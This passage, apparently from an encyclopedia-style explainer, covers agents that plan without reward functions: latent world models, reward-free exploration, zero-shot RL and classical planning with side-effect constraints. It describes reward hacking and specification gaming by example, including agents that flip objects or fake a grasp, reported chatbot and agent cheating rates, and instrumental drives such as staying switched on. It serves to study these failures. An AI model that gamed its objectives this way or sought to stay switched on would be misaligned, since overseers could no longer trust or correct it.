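# Planning without a reward function, and how to give goals to capable agents

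## Rewards, goals and planning

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Most theory about agents defines an agent's goal with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. The designer builds the agent to maximize the expected total of those numbers. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, is based on this idea.

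Some agents plan without a reward function. Users instead give them a picture to match, a condition to make true, a probability distribution over what they should expect to observe, a target range, or an instruction in words. One reason is practical, since recordings of robots at work are much easier to get than recordings in which somebody has rated every moment. The other is safety, since a capable agent that maximizes a slightly wrong reward may do something its designer never wanted.

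### A robot, a cup and a shelf

The usual vocabulary for a task such as moving a cup from a table to a shelf with a robot arm comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets it out compactly. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the cup is, the angle of each joint and whether the gripper is open. An action is something the robot can do next, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. For example, closing the gripper around the cup usually secures it but occasionally knocks it over. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

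The simplest reward function for this task gives 1 at the moment the cup comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other moment. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it might produce.

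Suppose a hasty policy shelves the cup at step 10 nine times out of ten and drops it the tenth time, while a careful policy always shelves it at step 20. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the hasty policy has a value of about 0.54 and the careful one about 0.36. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the careful policy is slightly better, at 0.818 against 0.814. The discount factor determines how much risk of dropping the cup is acceptable to save ten steps. A designer who wrote down "1 for a shelved cup" probably did not think about that trade-off.

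Without the reward function, this model still completely describes how the world responds, but not what anyone wants. This separation matters because an agent can learn how the world responds long before anyone gives it a task.

Many researchers doubt that the separation does much to avoid rewards. According to the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that this holds for goals that meet certain consistency conditions. In one version of the problem they consider, the preferences are the agent's own, and it computes the reward from its own observations. In the other, the preferences belong to a designer who wants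 a separate agent to pursue them. The cup robot is an example of the second version, because a person wants the cup on the shelf.

### Planning from a picture

Now give the robot a photograph of the cup on the shelf in place of the reward. Song, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LaLa-World*, explain planning with nearly the same example. A person who wants to put a cup down on a crowded table imagines how several movements would turn out and picks the one that brings the cup closest to the right spot. A robot can do likewise if it has a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions, and a planner, the part that searches over possible actions and picks which to take. In systems of the kind Song and colleagues study, the work goes like this:

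1. A neural network called an encoder turns the current camera image into a set of numbers, and does the same to the photograph. The space of such internal summaries is the latent space.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences, each $H$ steps long.
3. The world model predicts where in latent space each sequence would end.
4. The planner gives each sequence a planning cost, the squared distance between the predicted end point and the photograph's summary: $C = \|\hat{e}_{t+H} - e_{\text{goal}}\|^2$.
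5. The planner keeps the cheapest sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. This search procedure is the cross-entropy method.
6. The robot carries out the opening part of the best sequence. Where the task calls for it, the robot then looks again and plans afresh.

This robot has no reward function that assigns 1 to a shelved cup. Its goal specification, which is what a person gives the agent to say what is wanted, is the photograph, and the planner minimizes a latent distance, meaning a distance between summaries of images. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026), which uses the same kind of cost function, states that repeated planning moves the agent toward the goal only if a smaller latent distance reflects real progress. It might not. For example, if the arm is beside the shelf in the photograph, moving the empty gripper to the shelf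 could make the camera image look more like the photograph while the cup stays on the table.

### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Writers call an agent "reward-free" for at least three different reasons, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what the agent doesn't need.

The phrase often means that training used no reward. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) uses it this way. Its training data consist of recorded camera observations and actions, with no reward labels. The cup robot could learn from hours of recordings of an arm pushing and lifting things, with nobody marking which movements were good. The phrase can also mean that the user supplies no reward at planning time and states the goal in some other form, such as the photograph. It can also mean that nothing inside the agent scores all plans on a single scale.

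An agent can have any one of these properties and lack the others. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) describes a method that trains on data without rewards but specifies the task at test time as a reward function, equal to 1 when the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. Conversely, a robot whose world model learned from rewards could still plan toward a goal given as a photograph. The same network design can also be trained with or without rewards. TD-MPC2, a well-known world-model agent, ordinarily learns from rewards, but Song and colleagues retrained its world model without them to compare it with their own.

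The robot with the photograph does have a single score, its planning cost. Removing that score requires changing how the agent compares plans. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* for agents that receive several separate rewards and never have to add them up. A cup robot might have one reward for keeping clear of people and another for shelving the cup, and compare plans on the cup only when they are equally good for the people. This strict priority is called a lexicographic ordering, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that it is one of the forms of utility that a single number cannot represent. Adding the two rewards with weights would let a large enough gain in speed outweigh a little more risk to a bystander, which strict priority never allows. The robot still has rewards, both in training and afterwards, but no single score.

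| Cup robot | No reward in training | No reward at planning time | No single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by trial and error from the 0-or-1 reward | false | false | false |
| Learns from unrated recordings, then receives a reward function | true | false | false |
| Learns from unrated recordings, then receives a photograph | true | true | false |
| Learns and plans with two rewards in strict order, people before cup | false | false | true |
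| Learns from unrated recordings, then takes any plan whose predicted results fall within set limits | true | true | true |

The last row is debatable, since anyone can score each acceptable plan 1 and the rest 0. The practical difference is that this robot has no reason to prefer one acceptable plan to another, so nothing drives it to look for an extreme one.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

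The main reason people want to do without a reward is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. Suppose the shelf is exactly as far above the table as the cup is tall. Early in training the robot moves at random, so it almost never shelves the cup and almost never receives its reward of 1. To help, the designer rewards the height of the cup's underside instead. The robot learns to turn the cup upside down on the table. This raises the underside to the level of the shelf, so the robot receives as much reward as it would for shelving the cup.

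*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to miss one of these requirements.

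This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1975 work by Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The height of the cup's underside was a good sign that the cup was on the shelf as long as nobody was trying to increase that height. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* why stronger optimization makes the problem worse. A proxy, a measure that stands in for the real objective, tends to agree with that objective in familiar cases, but strong optimization carries the agent into unfamiliar ones, where the agreement breaks down. In some experiments, the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising.

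Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let $J_1$ be the value under the height reward and $J_2$ the value under the shelving reward. Let $\pi$ be the policy that carries the cup and $\pi'$ the policy that flips it. Flipping has a higher value under the height reward because it is quicker and more reliable, but it is worth nothing under the shelving reward, so the two rewards form a hackable pair.

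Nearly every pair is hackable. If all policies are considered, including those that choose partly by chance, the only exceptions are pairs whose two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one function is constant, so it ranks no policy above another. If only a few policies are considered, more pairs can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because a policy that scores higher on it never leaves the house less clean overall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

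This standard is demanding, and it concerns what could go wrong rather than what usually does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Experimental results are mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2022) that built proxy rewards by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings.

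Newer systems still have this problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its chatbots' growing fondness for goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to answers where the personality was switched off. Agents that cheat on their tasks are a more serious problem. The security company Gray Swan measures how often they cheat across 25 ordinary scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rates for models from November 2026 range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence conflicts on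 whether they hack more often.

The evidence suggests that removing the reward would not make an agent safe from problems like reward hacking. Rogero points to image classifiers that learned to spot pneumonia from labelled chest scans, without reinforcement learning. They picked up on which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models game a stated objective even without training on the task. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that the gap between measure and aim is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

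OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early attempt to avoid hand-written rewards, ran into the same problem. People compared pairs of video clips, and the system worked out a reward function from their choices. About 900 of these judgments were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The cup robot with the photograph could fail in a similar way, because its planning cost is also a proxy. Holding the cup close to the lens at the right angle might match the picture fairly well.

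### Four questions to ask of any design

Since the label "reward-free" leaves so much open, it is more informative to ask four things about any agent that plans toward a goal:

1. Who supplies the goal, and when?
2. In what form does the goal arrive?
3. What does the planner actually compare when it chooses between plans?
4. What limits the means it may use?

A designer gives the robot trained by trial and error its goal before training, as a reward function. If the robot has no separate planner, the returns of different behaviours are compared during training. Changing the goal generally means more training. A user gives the robot with the photograph its goal after training, and can replace it a minute later with another photograph. The user thinks of the goal as a cup on a shelf, but the planner compares distances in latent space, so it can make errors when those distances don't match the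 user's goal.

A goal photograph does little to constrain how the robot reaches the goal. The planning cost depends only on the predicted state at the end of the plan, so a plan that knocks over a glass outside the camera's view has the same cost as one that leaves the glass standing. A reward of 1 for shelving the cup and 0 otherwise has the same defect. In practice, the robot's limited foresight is its main restraint. For example, the planner in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* starts from a cost based on predictions 25 steps ahead. This limit on ability loosens as world models improve. A planner that could predict much further ahead might find that very different goals call for the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. A photograph of a cup would not rule out those means.

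## Learning the world first and receiving the objective later

A robot that has learned how cups, grippers and shelves behave could use that knowledge for many tasks. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea as a problem where an agent collects all its data before anyone tells it the task. They wanted to save data, because engineers often find a reward function by trial and error and an agent that explores afresh for each attempt needs a lot of it. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a regulator may want to judge a deployed system by several safety criteria after the data are collected.

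### Exploring without a reward

Reward-free exploration has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each and records the states it visits and the actions it takes, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, with each step's reward between 0 and 1, but can no longer act in the environment. It must use its records to compute a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. With high probability, the agent must be able to do this for every reward function at once, including any that an adversary designs.

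An adversary could put all the reward on whichever state the agent explored least, so the agent has to explore thoroughly. But some states are almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues observe that such states contribute very little to the return of any policy, so the agent can ignore them. They call a state $s$ at step $h$ $\delta$-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$:

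$$\max_{\pi} P_h^{\pi}(s) \geq \delta$$

In the toy example, even the policy most likely to reach a certain state gets there only once in a million tries, so an agent with a threshold of one in 100,000 can skip that state. The full algorithm uses a threshold of $\delta = \epsilon / (2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states. There are $SH$ combinations of state and step, and reaching any one of them can affect the return by at most $H$, so skipping all those below the threshold changes the expected return by at most $SH \cdot \delta \cdot H = \epsilon/2$.

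The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and step, the agent gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then finds policies that get there.
2. The agent stores these policies, changing each one so that it picks a random action on arrival. This way it tries every action in every significant state.
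3. It runs policies drawn at random from the store and records what happens.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
5. When a reward function arrives, a standard planner computes a good policy for the estimated world.

The explorer does use rewards, but only to decide where to go next. "Reward-free" here means that nobody supplies a reward for the task until the planning phase.

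The same data can be used for every reward function because the model estimated from it predicts every policy's return to within $\epsilon$, whatever the reward. The model may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen policy's, each by up to $\epsilon$. If the planner adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the chosen policy's return is within $3\epsilon$ of the best policy's.

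### How much exploration is enough

Jin and colleagues proved both an upper and a lower bound on the number of episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is small, their results are:

$$\text{enough: } \frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } \frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions. Halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ or doubling the number of states $S$ quadruples the number of episodes. An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, a factor of $S$ fewer.

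The extra factor comes from having to prepare for any reward. If the agent knows the reward, it only needs to learn one number for each action, which is how good the next state will be on average. If the reward could be anything, it needs to learn the probability of every possible next state. The proof of the lower bound uses a state from which every action leads to one of many end states, with nearly equal probabilities. Suitable rewards on the end states expose any sizeable error in the agent's estimates. The proof then places many copies of this state in a branching tree, so the agent has to learn each one separately.

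Later work closed the gap between the bounds. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reduced $H^5$ to $H^4$ by having the agent go wherever its predictions might be most wrong, instead of targeting states one by one. Ménard and others reached $H^3$ the following year. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that no algorithm can improve on $H^3$, apart from logarithmic factors, when transition probabilities may change from step to step. The agent needs fewer episodes if designers care about only a limited number of fixed rewards. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are then enough for high accuracy, even if the agent doesn't know the rewards while exploring. This is essentially the number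 it would need if it knew a single reward from the start.

These results apply to worlds small enough to list state by state. An arm with seven joints, each rounded to one of ten positions, already has ten million states, so $S^2$ is $10^{14}$. Real robots need a method that generalizes from states they have seen to similar ones.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent trains neural networks before it knows the task, then turns a new reward function into a policy without further training.

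An early approach uses successor features. The designer chooses some features of each state, such as whether the cup is on the shelf and whether a glass has fallen over. For each of a range of policies, the agent learns the expected discounted total of each feature. If the reward is 1 for a shelved cup and −5 for a fallen glass, the agent can calculate a policy's value by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. But it can't represent a reward for keeping the table dry if wetness isn't among the features. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that the guarantee of an optimal policy covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

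Forward-backward representations avoid hand-picked features. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives a compact description. The method trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose outputs are lists of $d$ numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results estimates how often the agent will visit a state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a policy labelled $z$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the reference data. Given a new reward $r$, the agent computes a label and acts on it:

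$$z_r = \mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)], \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

The label is an average of $B$ over sample states, each weighted by its reward. The agent then compares single actions, without searching over long sequences.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to control a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, after training in simulation. The same network can take a reward function, a body pose to reach or a recorded motion to follow. In simulated tests with rewards, the version designed for the real robot had an average return of 222, against 299 for an idealized version with full information and no variation in the physics. Training used no task rewards, but it did use other rewards, including penalties for things like pushing joints to their limits and a learned score for moving like a human. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*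 (2025) calls forward-backward training "pseudo reward-free" for a different reason: the networks need task labels during training.

No practical system of this kind handles every reward well. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers per label as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer, the agent's estimates of value will always be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. They also found that training may not converge, because the networks and the policies depend on each other. Their simpler variant, which learns from one fixed policy and improves on it once, performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains. A separate paper, *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*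 (2026), extends systems of this kind to objectives that are not sums of rewards over time.

### Why general agents need a world model

Work on reward-free exploration shows that an agent with an accurate enough world model can plan for any reward. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to the converse. An agent that does well on a rich enough set of goals must contain an accurate world model, even if its designers never built one in.

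Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible accidents such as a shattered cup.

The goals are conditions without rewards. A basic goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in it is its depth. Several sequences can be joined with "or" into one goal. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

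The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its probability of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \geq (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is a form of regret bound, the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below the best policy's. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

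Someone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then recover its world model. Suppose the cup robot's gripper secures the cup with probability 0.8, and an observer wants to find this number. The observer lets the robot bet either that the grip will hold at most $r$ times in ten attempts or that it will hold more than $r$ times. Each bet requires a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. With $r = 7$, the second bet wins 68% of the time, so an optimal robot takes it. With $r = 8$, the first bet wins 62% of the time, so the robot switches. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84 before the robot has attempted a single grip. Bets on more attempts would narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every transition yields a complete world model.

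If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.8$ and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.057 for an optimal agent and 0.08 for an agent that is only guaranteed to reach half the best success rate. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If $p = 0.001$, the bound for the optimal agent is about 0.0045, more than four times $p$. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while knowing little about how likely a rare accident is. A second theorem shows that agents that only pursue goals for the very next step don't need a world model.

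Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error of the recovered models still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The test goals are unusual because they have no time limit, so after its first move an agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random. It only has to judge correctly which of two events is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The theorem is therefore weaker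 evidence about an agent that is excellent at household chores but has never had to compare such probabilities. It also concerns what information the agent's choices contain, and doesn't establish that the agent uses that information to plan.

### What separation does for objectives

In reward-free exploration, the agent learns a table of transition probabilities, and the reward function is separate. A person can read, replace or withdraw the reward function without changing the table, so mistakes in the reward are easier to fix. If the designer again rewards the height of the cup's underside, they can see the flipped cup in the predicted outcome before the robot moves, then write a better reward without collecting new data.

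Reading the reward function alone might not have revealed the problem, since a reward for height looks harmless. Reward hacking remains possible because the planning phase maximizes whatever reward it receives. The guarantee of a near-optimal policy for every reward also covers badly written ones.

Jin and colleagues allow adversarial rewards to make their guarantee as strong as possible. Taken literally, the guarantee also covers malicious goals, so an intruder who can set the reward gets as good a policy as the owner does. Withdrawing a goal leaves the agent's competence available to whoever sets the next one. Richens and colleagues make the related point that, for agents in general, an accurate world model can yield good policies for any well-defined objective, including tasks the agent never trained on. Deciding who may set the goal therefore matters as much as checking what the goal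 is.

Exploration is also risky, because an agent that has to visit every significant state will visit those in which it has knocked over a glass, and without a reward it has no reason to avoid them. The humanoid's fixed penalties partly address this by shaping its behaviour whatever task the user chooses, but they are also objectives that the user cannot withdraw.

The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem receive the goal as an explicit input, but not all capable agents do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no label for their task or surroundings and have to rely on their own history, so any knowledge they have of the world must be in their memory. Someone who wanted to change what such an agent was doing would have no separate goal to edit.

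Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. Their method requires knowing the agent's goal as well as its choices. If the agent were pursuing a goal other than the one it was given, its choices would not be reliable evidence of what it had learned, and the extracted model could be wrong.

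## Goals stated as conditions to be made true

People write a classical planner's world model by hand, as a list of what each action requires and changes, so nobody has to extract it. They write the goal in the same vocabulary, as a set of facts that must be true when the plan ends. Classical planning is the oldest kind of planning without a reward. In the master's thesis *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui (2024) traces its standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), to the first International Planning Competition in 1998 and to an earlier language, STRIPS, from 1971. A classical planner has no reward in training, because it isn't trained, and its user gives it no reward at planning time.

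### Searching for a plan

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, give the usual definition. A STRIPS problem consists of a set of possible facts $F$, the facts $I$ that are true at the start, a set of actions $A$ and a goal $G$, which is also a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, an add list of facts that it makes true and a delete list of facts that it makes false. Every other fact stays as it was. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the action leads to this state:

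$$s' = (s \setminus \text{Del}(a)) \cup \text{Add}(a)$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing every fact in $G$.

Suppose the cup is on the table, the robot's hand is empty and a glass takes up the only space on the shelf. The goal is "cup on shelf", and the robot has five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cup | cup on table, hand empty | holding cup | cup on table, hand empty |
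| Shelve cup | holding cup, shelf clear | cup on shelf, hand empty | holding cup, shelf clear |
| Sweep glass off shelf | glass on shelf, hand empty | shelf clear, glass broken | glass on shelf |
| Lift glass | glass on shelf, hand empty | holding glass, shelf clear | glass on shelf, hand empty |
| Put glass on table | holding glass | glass on table, hand empty | holding glass |

A simple planner tries every possible single action, then every sequence of two, and so on:

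1. Three actions are possible at the start. Lifting the cup leads nowhere, because the robot's hand is then full and the shelf is still occupied. Sweeping the glass off clears the shelf, and so does lifting the glass.
2. After sweeping, the robot can lift the cup. After lifting the glass, it can put the glass on the table.
3. After sweeping the glass and lifting the cup, the robot can shelve the cup. The goal now holds, so the search stops.

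This plan breaks the glass. A plan that moves the glass to the table takes four actions, so the planner stops searching before it reaches that plan. Both plans succeed equally, since each makes "cup on shelf" true. Many planners minimize a measure such as the number of actions, but here that also favours breaking the glass.

Practical planners can't try every combination of facts. The nine facts in this example allow $2^9 = 512$ combinations, and 30 facts would allow more than a billion. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal to decide which states to explore first. Even so, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

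### Goals about the whole plan

A goal that concerns only the last state can't forbid breaking a glass and sweeping up the pieces. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, extended PDDL with goals that apply to the whole sequence of states. The main ones are:

| Goal | When a plan satisfies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| at end $\phi$ | $\phi$ holds in the last state | The cup ends up on the shelf |
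| always $\phi$ | $\phi$ holds in every state | The glass is never broken |
| sometime $\phi$ | $\phi$ holds in at least one state | The robot visits the sink |
| sometime-before $\phi\ \psi$ | Whenever $\phi$ holds, $\psi$ held in an earlier state | The cup never reaches the shelf before the robot has washed it |
| sometime-after $\phi\ \psi$ | Whenever $\phi$ holds, $\psi$ holds then or later | If the robot opens a drawer, the drawer is later shut |

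Goals can be written in temporal logic, which computer scientists developed to specify how programs should behave over time. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines a version for sequences that end, as plans do. Its basic temporal operators, "next" and "until", are used to define others. "Eventually $\phi$" means that $\phi$ holds at some point in the sequence, and "always $\phi$" means that it holds at every point. The paper shows that a whole STRIPS problem can be written as one formula, with the rules for the actions as "always" statements and the goal as "eventually $G$". A plan exists exactly when some sequence of states satisfies the formula.

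These goals need careful wording. "Always eventually $\phi$" means that $\phi$ keeps recurring if the sequence is endless, but only that $\phi$ holds in the last state if the sequence ends. A rule that a passenger must have paid at some time before boarding a bus would also let the passenger pay once and ride forever. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) gives a stricter formula, which requires a payment since the last time the passenger boarded.

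De Giacomo and colleagues use a logic that refers only to the past, so a planner can check a goal against what has happened so far. To enforce washing before shelving, for example, the planner can add a fact, "the robot has washed the cup", which stays true once it becomes true. Their method adds such facts automatically, so ordinary planners can handle temporal goals with little extra work. When every action has a single predictable outcome, the worst-case complexity of planning is still PSPACE-complete.

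Adding "always: glass not broken" to the cup robot's goal rules out the three-step plan, so the planner finds the four-step one. In larger problems, a state that is harmless in itself can make later damage unavoidable. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022), Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues developed planners that learn to recognize such states during the search.

PDDL3 also allows soft goals, which a plan may violate with a penalty. The user gives each one a numerical weight, and the planner minimizes a total that can include the weights of violated goals along with quantities such as fuel use. This brings back a single score, so if keeping a glass intact is a soft goal with a weight of 5 and each action adds 1 to the total, the robot will break the glass to save six actions.

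### Side effects

Klassen and colleagues informally define a side effect as any state change that the goal didn't explicitly prescribe. Users can forbid a side effect in temporal logic, but only if they think of it.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives an early example of a goal achieved in a harmful way, in which a software agent brings disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper proposes two kinds of standing constraint. "Dont-disturb" forbids the agent from making a condition false, and takes priority over the user's goal. "Restore" requires the agent to put things back afterwards, such as compressing a file again after reading it, unless doing so conflicts with the goal. If a dont-disturb constraint forbids deleting files that have no backup, the agent must back up such a file before deleting it or find another way to free space. If it can do neither,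 it refuses the order.

If the glass is broken before the robot starts, no plan can satisfy an "always" constraint that the glass be unbroken, but "dont-disturb" only forbids further damage. Weld and Etzioni designed their constraints for an agent that accepts any plan meeting its goals and constraints. They note that giving the agent a utility function could force it to examine every plan to find the best.

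Someone still has to write each constraint. Klassen and colleagues looked for a general rule instead, starting with the idea of changing as few facts as possible. This doesn't help in the cup example, because it treats a broken glass as no worse than a moved one. Both plans change three facts that the goal doesn't mention: the cup is no longer on the table, the glass is no longer on the shelf, and the glass is either broken or on the table.

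A plan that minimizes side effects can still prevent other agents from reaching their goals. In one experiment, a robot truck leaked oil on every square it crossed, which stopped a beaver and a raccoon from going there. An ordinary plan caused 17 side effects and blocked all three goals the animals might have had. The plan with the fewest side effects caused 13 but still blocked all three goals. When the planner instead minimized the number of blocked goals, it blocked only one, but planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

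This approach requires a list of goals that others might have, and facts that can describe the damage. Klassen and colleagues suggest that planning researchers have mostly overlooked side effects because they write their models for particular tasks, often without symbols for anything else. If "glass broken" were missing from the cup robot's facts, none of these methods could protect the glass. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may become an important problem for future symbolic planners.

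### The plan the user expects

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in a paper also called *Goal Alignment*, offer an explanation for why users leave things out. A person chooses a goal by imagining what the agent will do with it. If the person is wrong about what the agent can do, or reasons badly about what it will do, a goal that seems adequate can lead to an unexpected result. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that this mismatch is one of the main causes of misspecified objectives, and that researchers have overlooked it by concentrating on the difficulties of reward functions. They chose classical planning to show that the problem remains without those difficulties.

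In one example, a user asks a household robot for tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of a cupboard, but the user expected good ones. The user may have forgotten to mention quality or may not have realized that the robot could use the poor leaves.

Let $D_R$ be the robot's model of its actions and $I_R$ the true starting state. $T(\pi, I_R, D_R)$ is the state that results from carrying out plan $\pi$. The user states a goal $G_H$ but really wants $G^*$, which includes $G_H$ and perhaps more. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan $\pi$ such that:

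$$T(\pi, I_R, D_R) \supseteq G_H \quad \text{but} \quad T(\pi, I_R, D_R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

A goal fails this test if some plan achieves everything the user said but not everything the user wanted. The test is strict, like Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, because a single bad plan is enough to fail it, even if the robot would never choose that plan. "Cup on shelf" fails because one plan puts the cup on the shelf but breaks the glass.

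The same mismatch can affect rewards. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has confused the two, so any reward that seems right to the supervisor makes the agent press the wrong switch. The paper concludes that there may be no single "true" reward function to recover.

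This example depends on its setup. Rewards attach to actions, and the agent takes no action after reaching an end state, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work despite the supervisor's confusion, and so would the goal "be in the safe state". The form of an objective therefore matters, because an objective about outcomes can still work when the supervisor is wrong about how to achieve them. Stating the objective as an outcome doesn't help in the tea example, where the user left part of the outcome unstated.

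### Finding the real goal by asking

Asking "is that all you want?" is unlikely to reveal the missing part of the goal. A user who can't imagine making tea without water won't think to mention water, but can easily answer if asked whether the tea must contain it.

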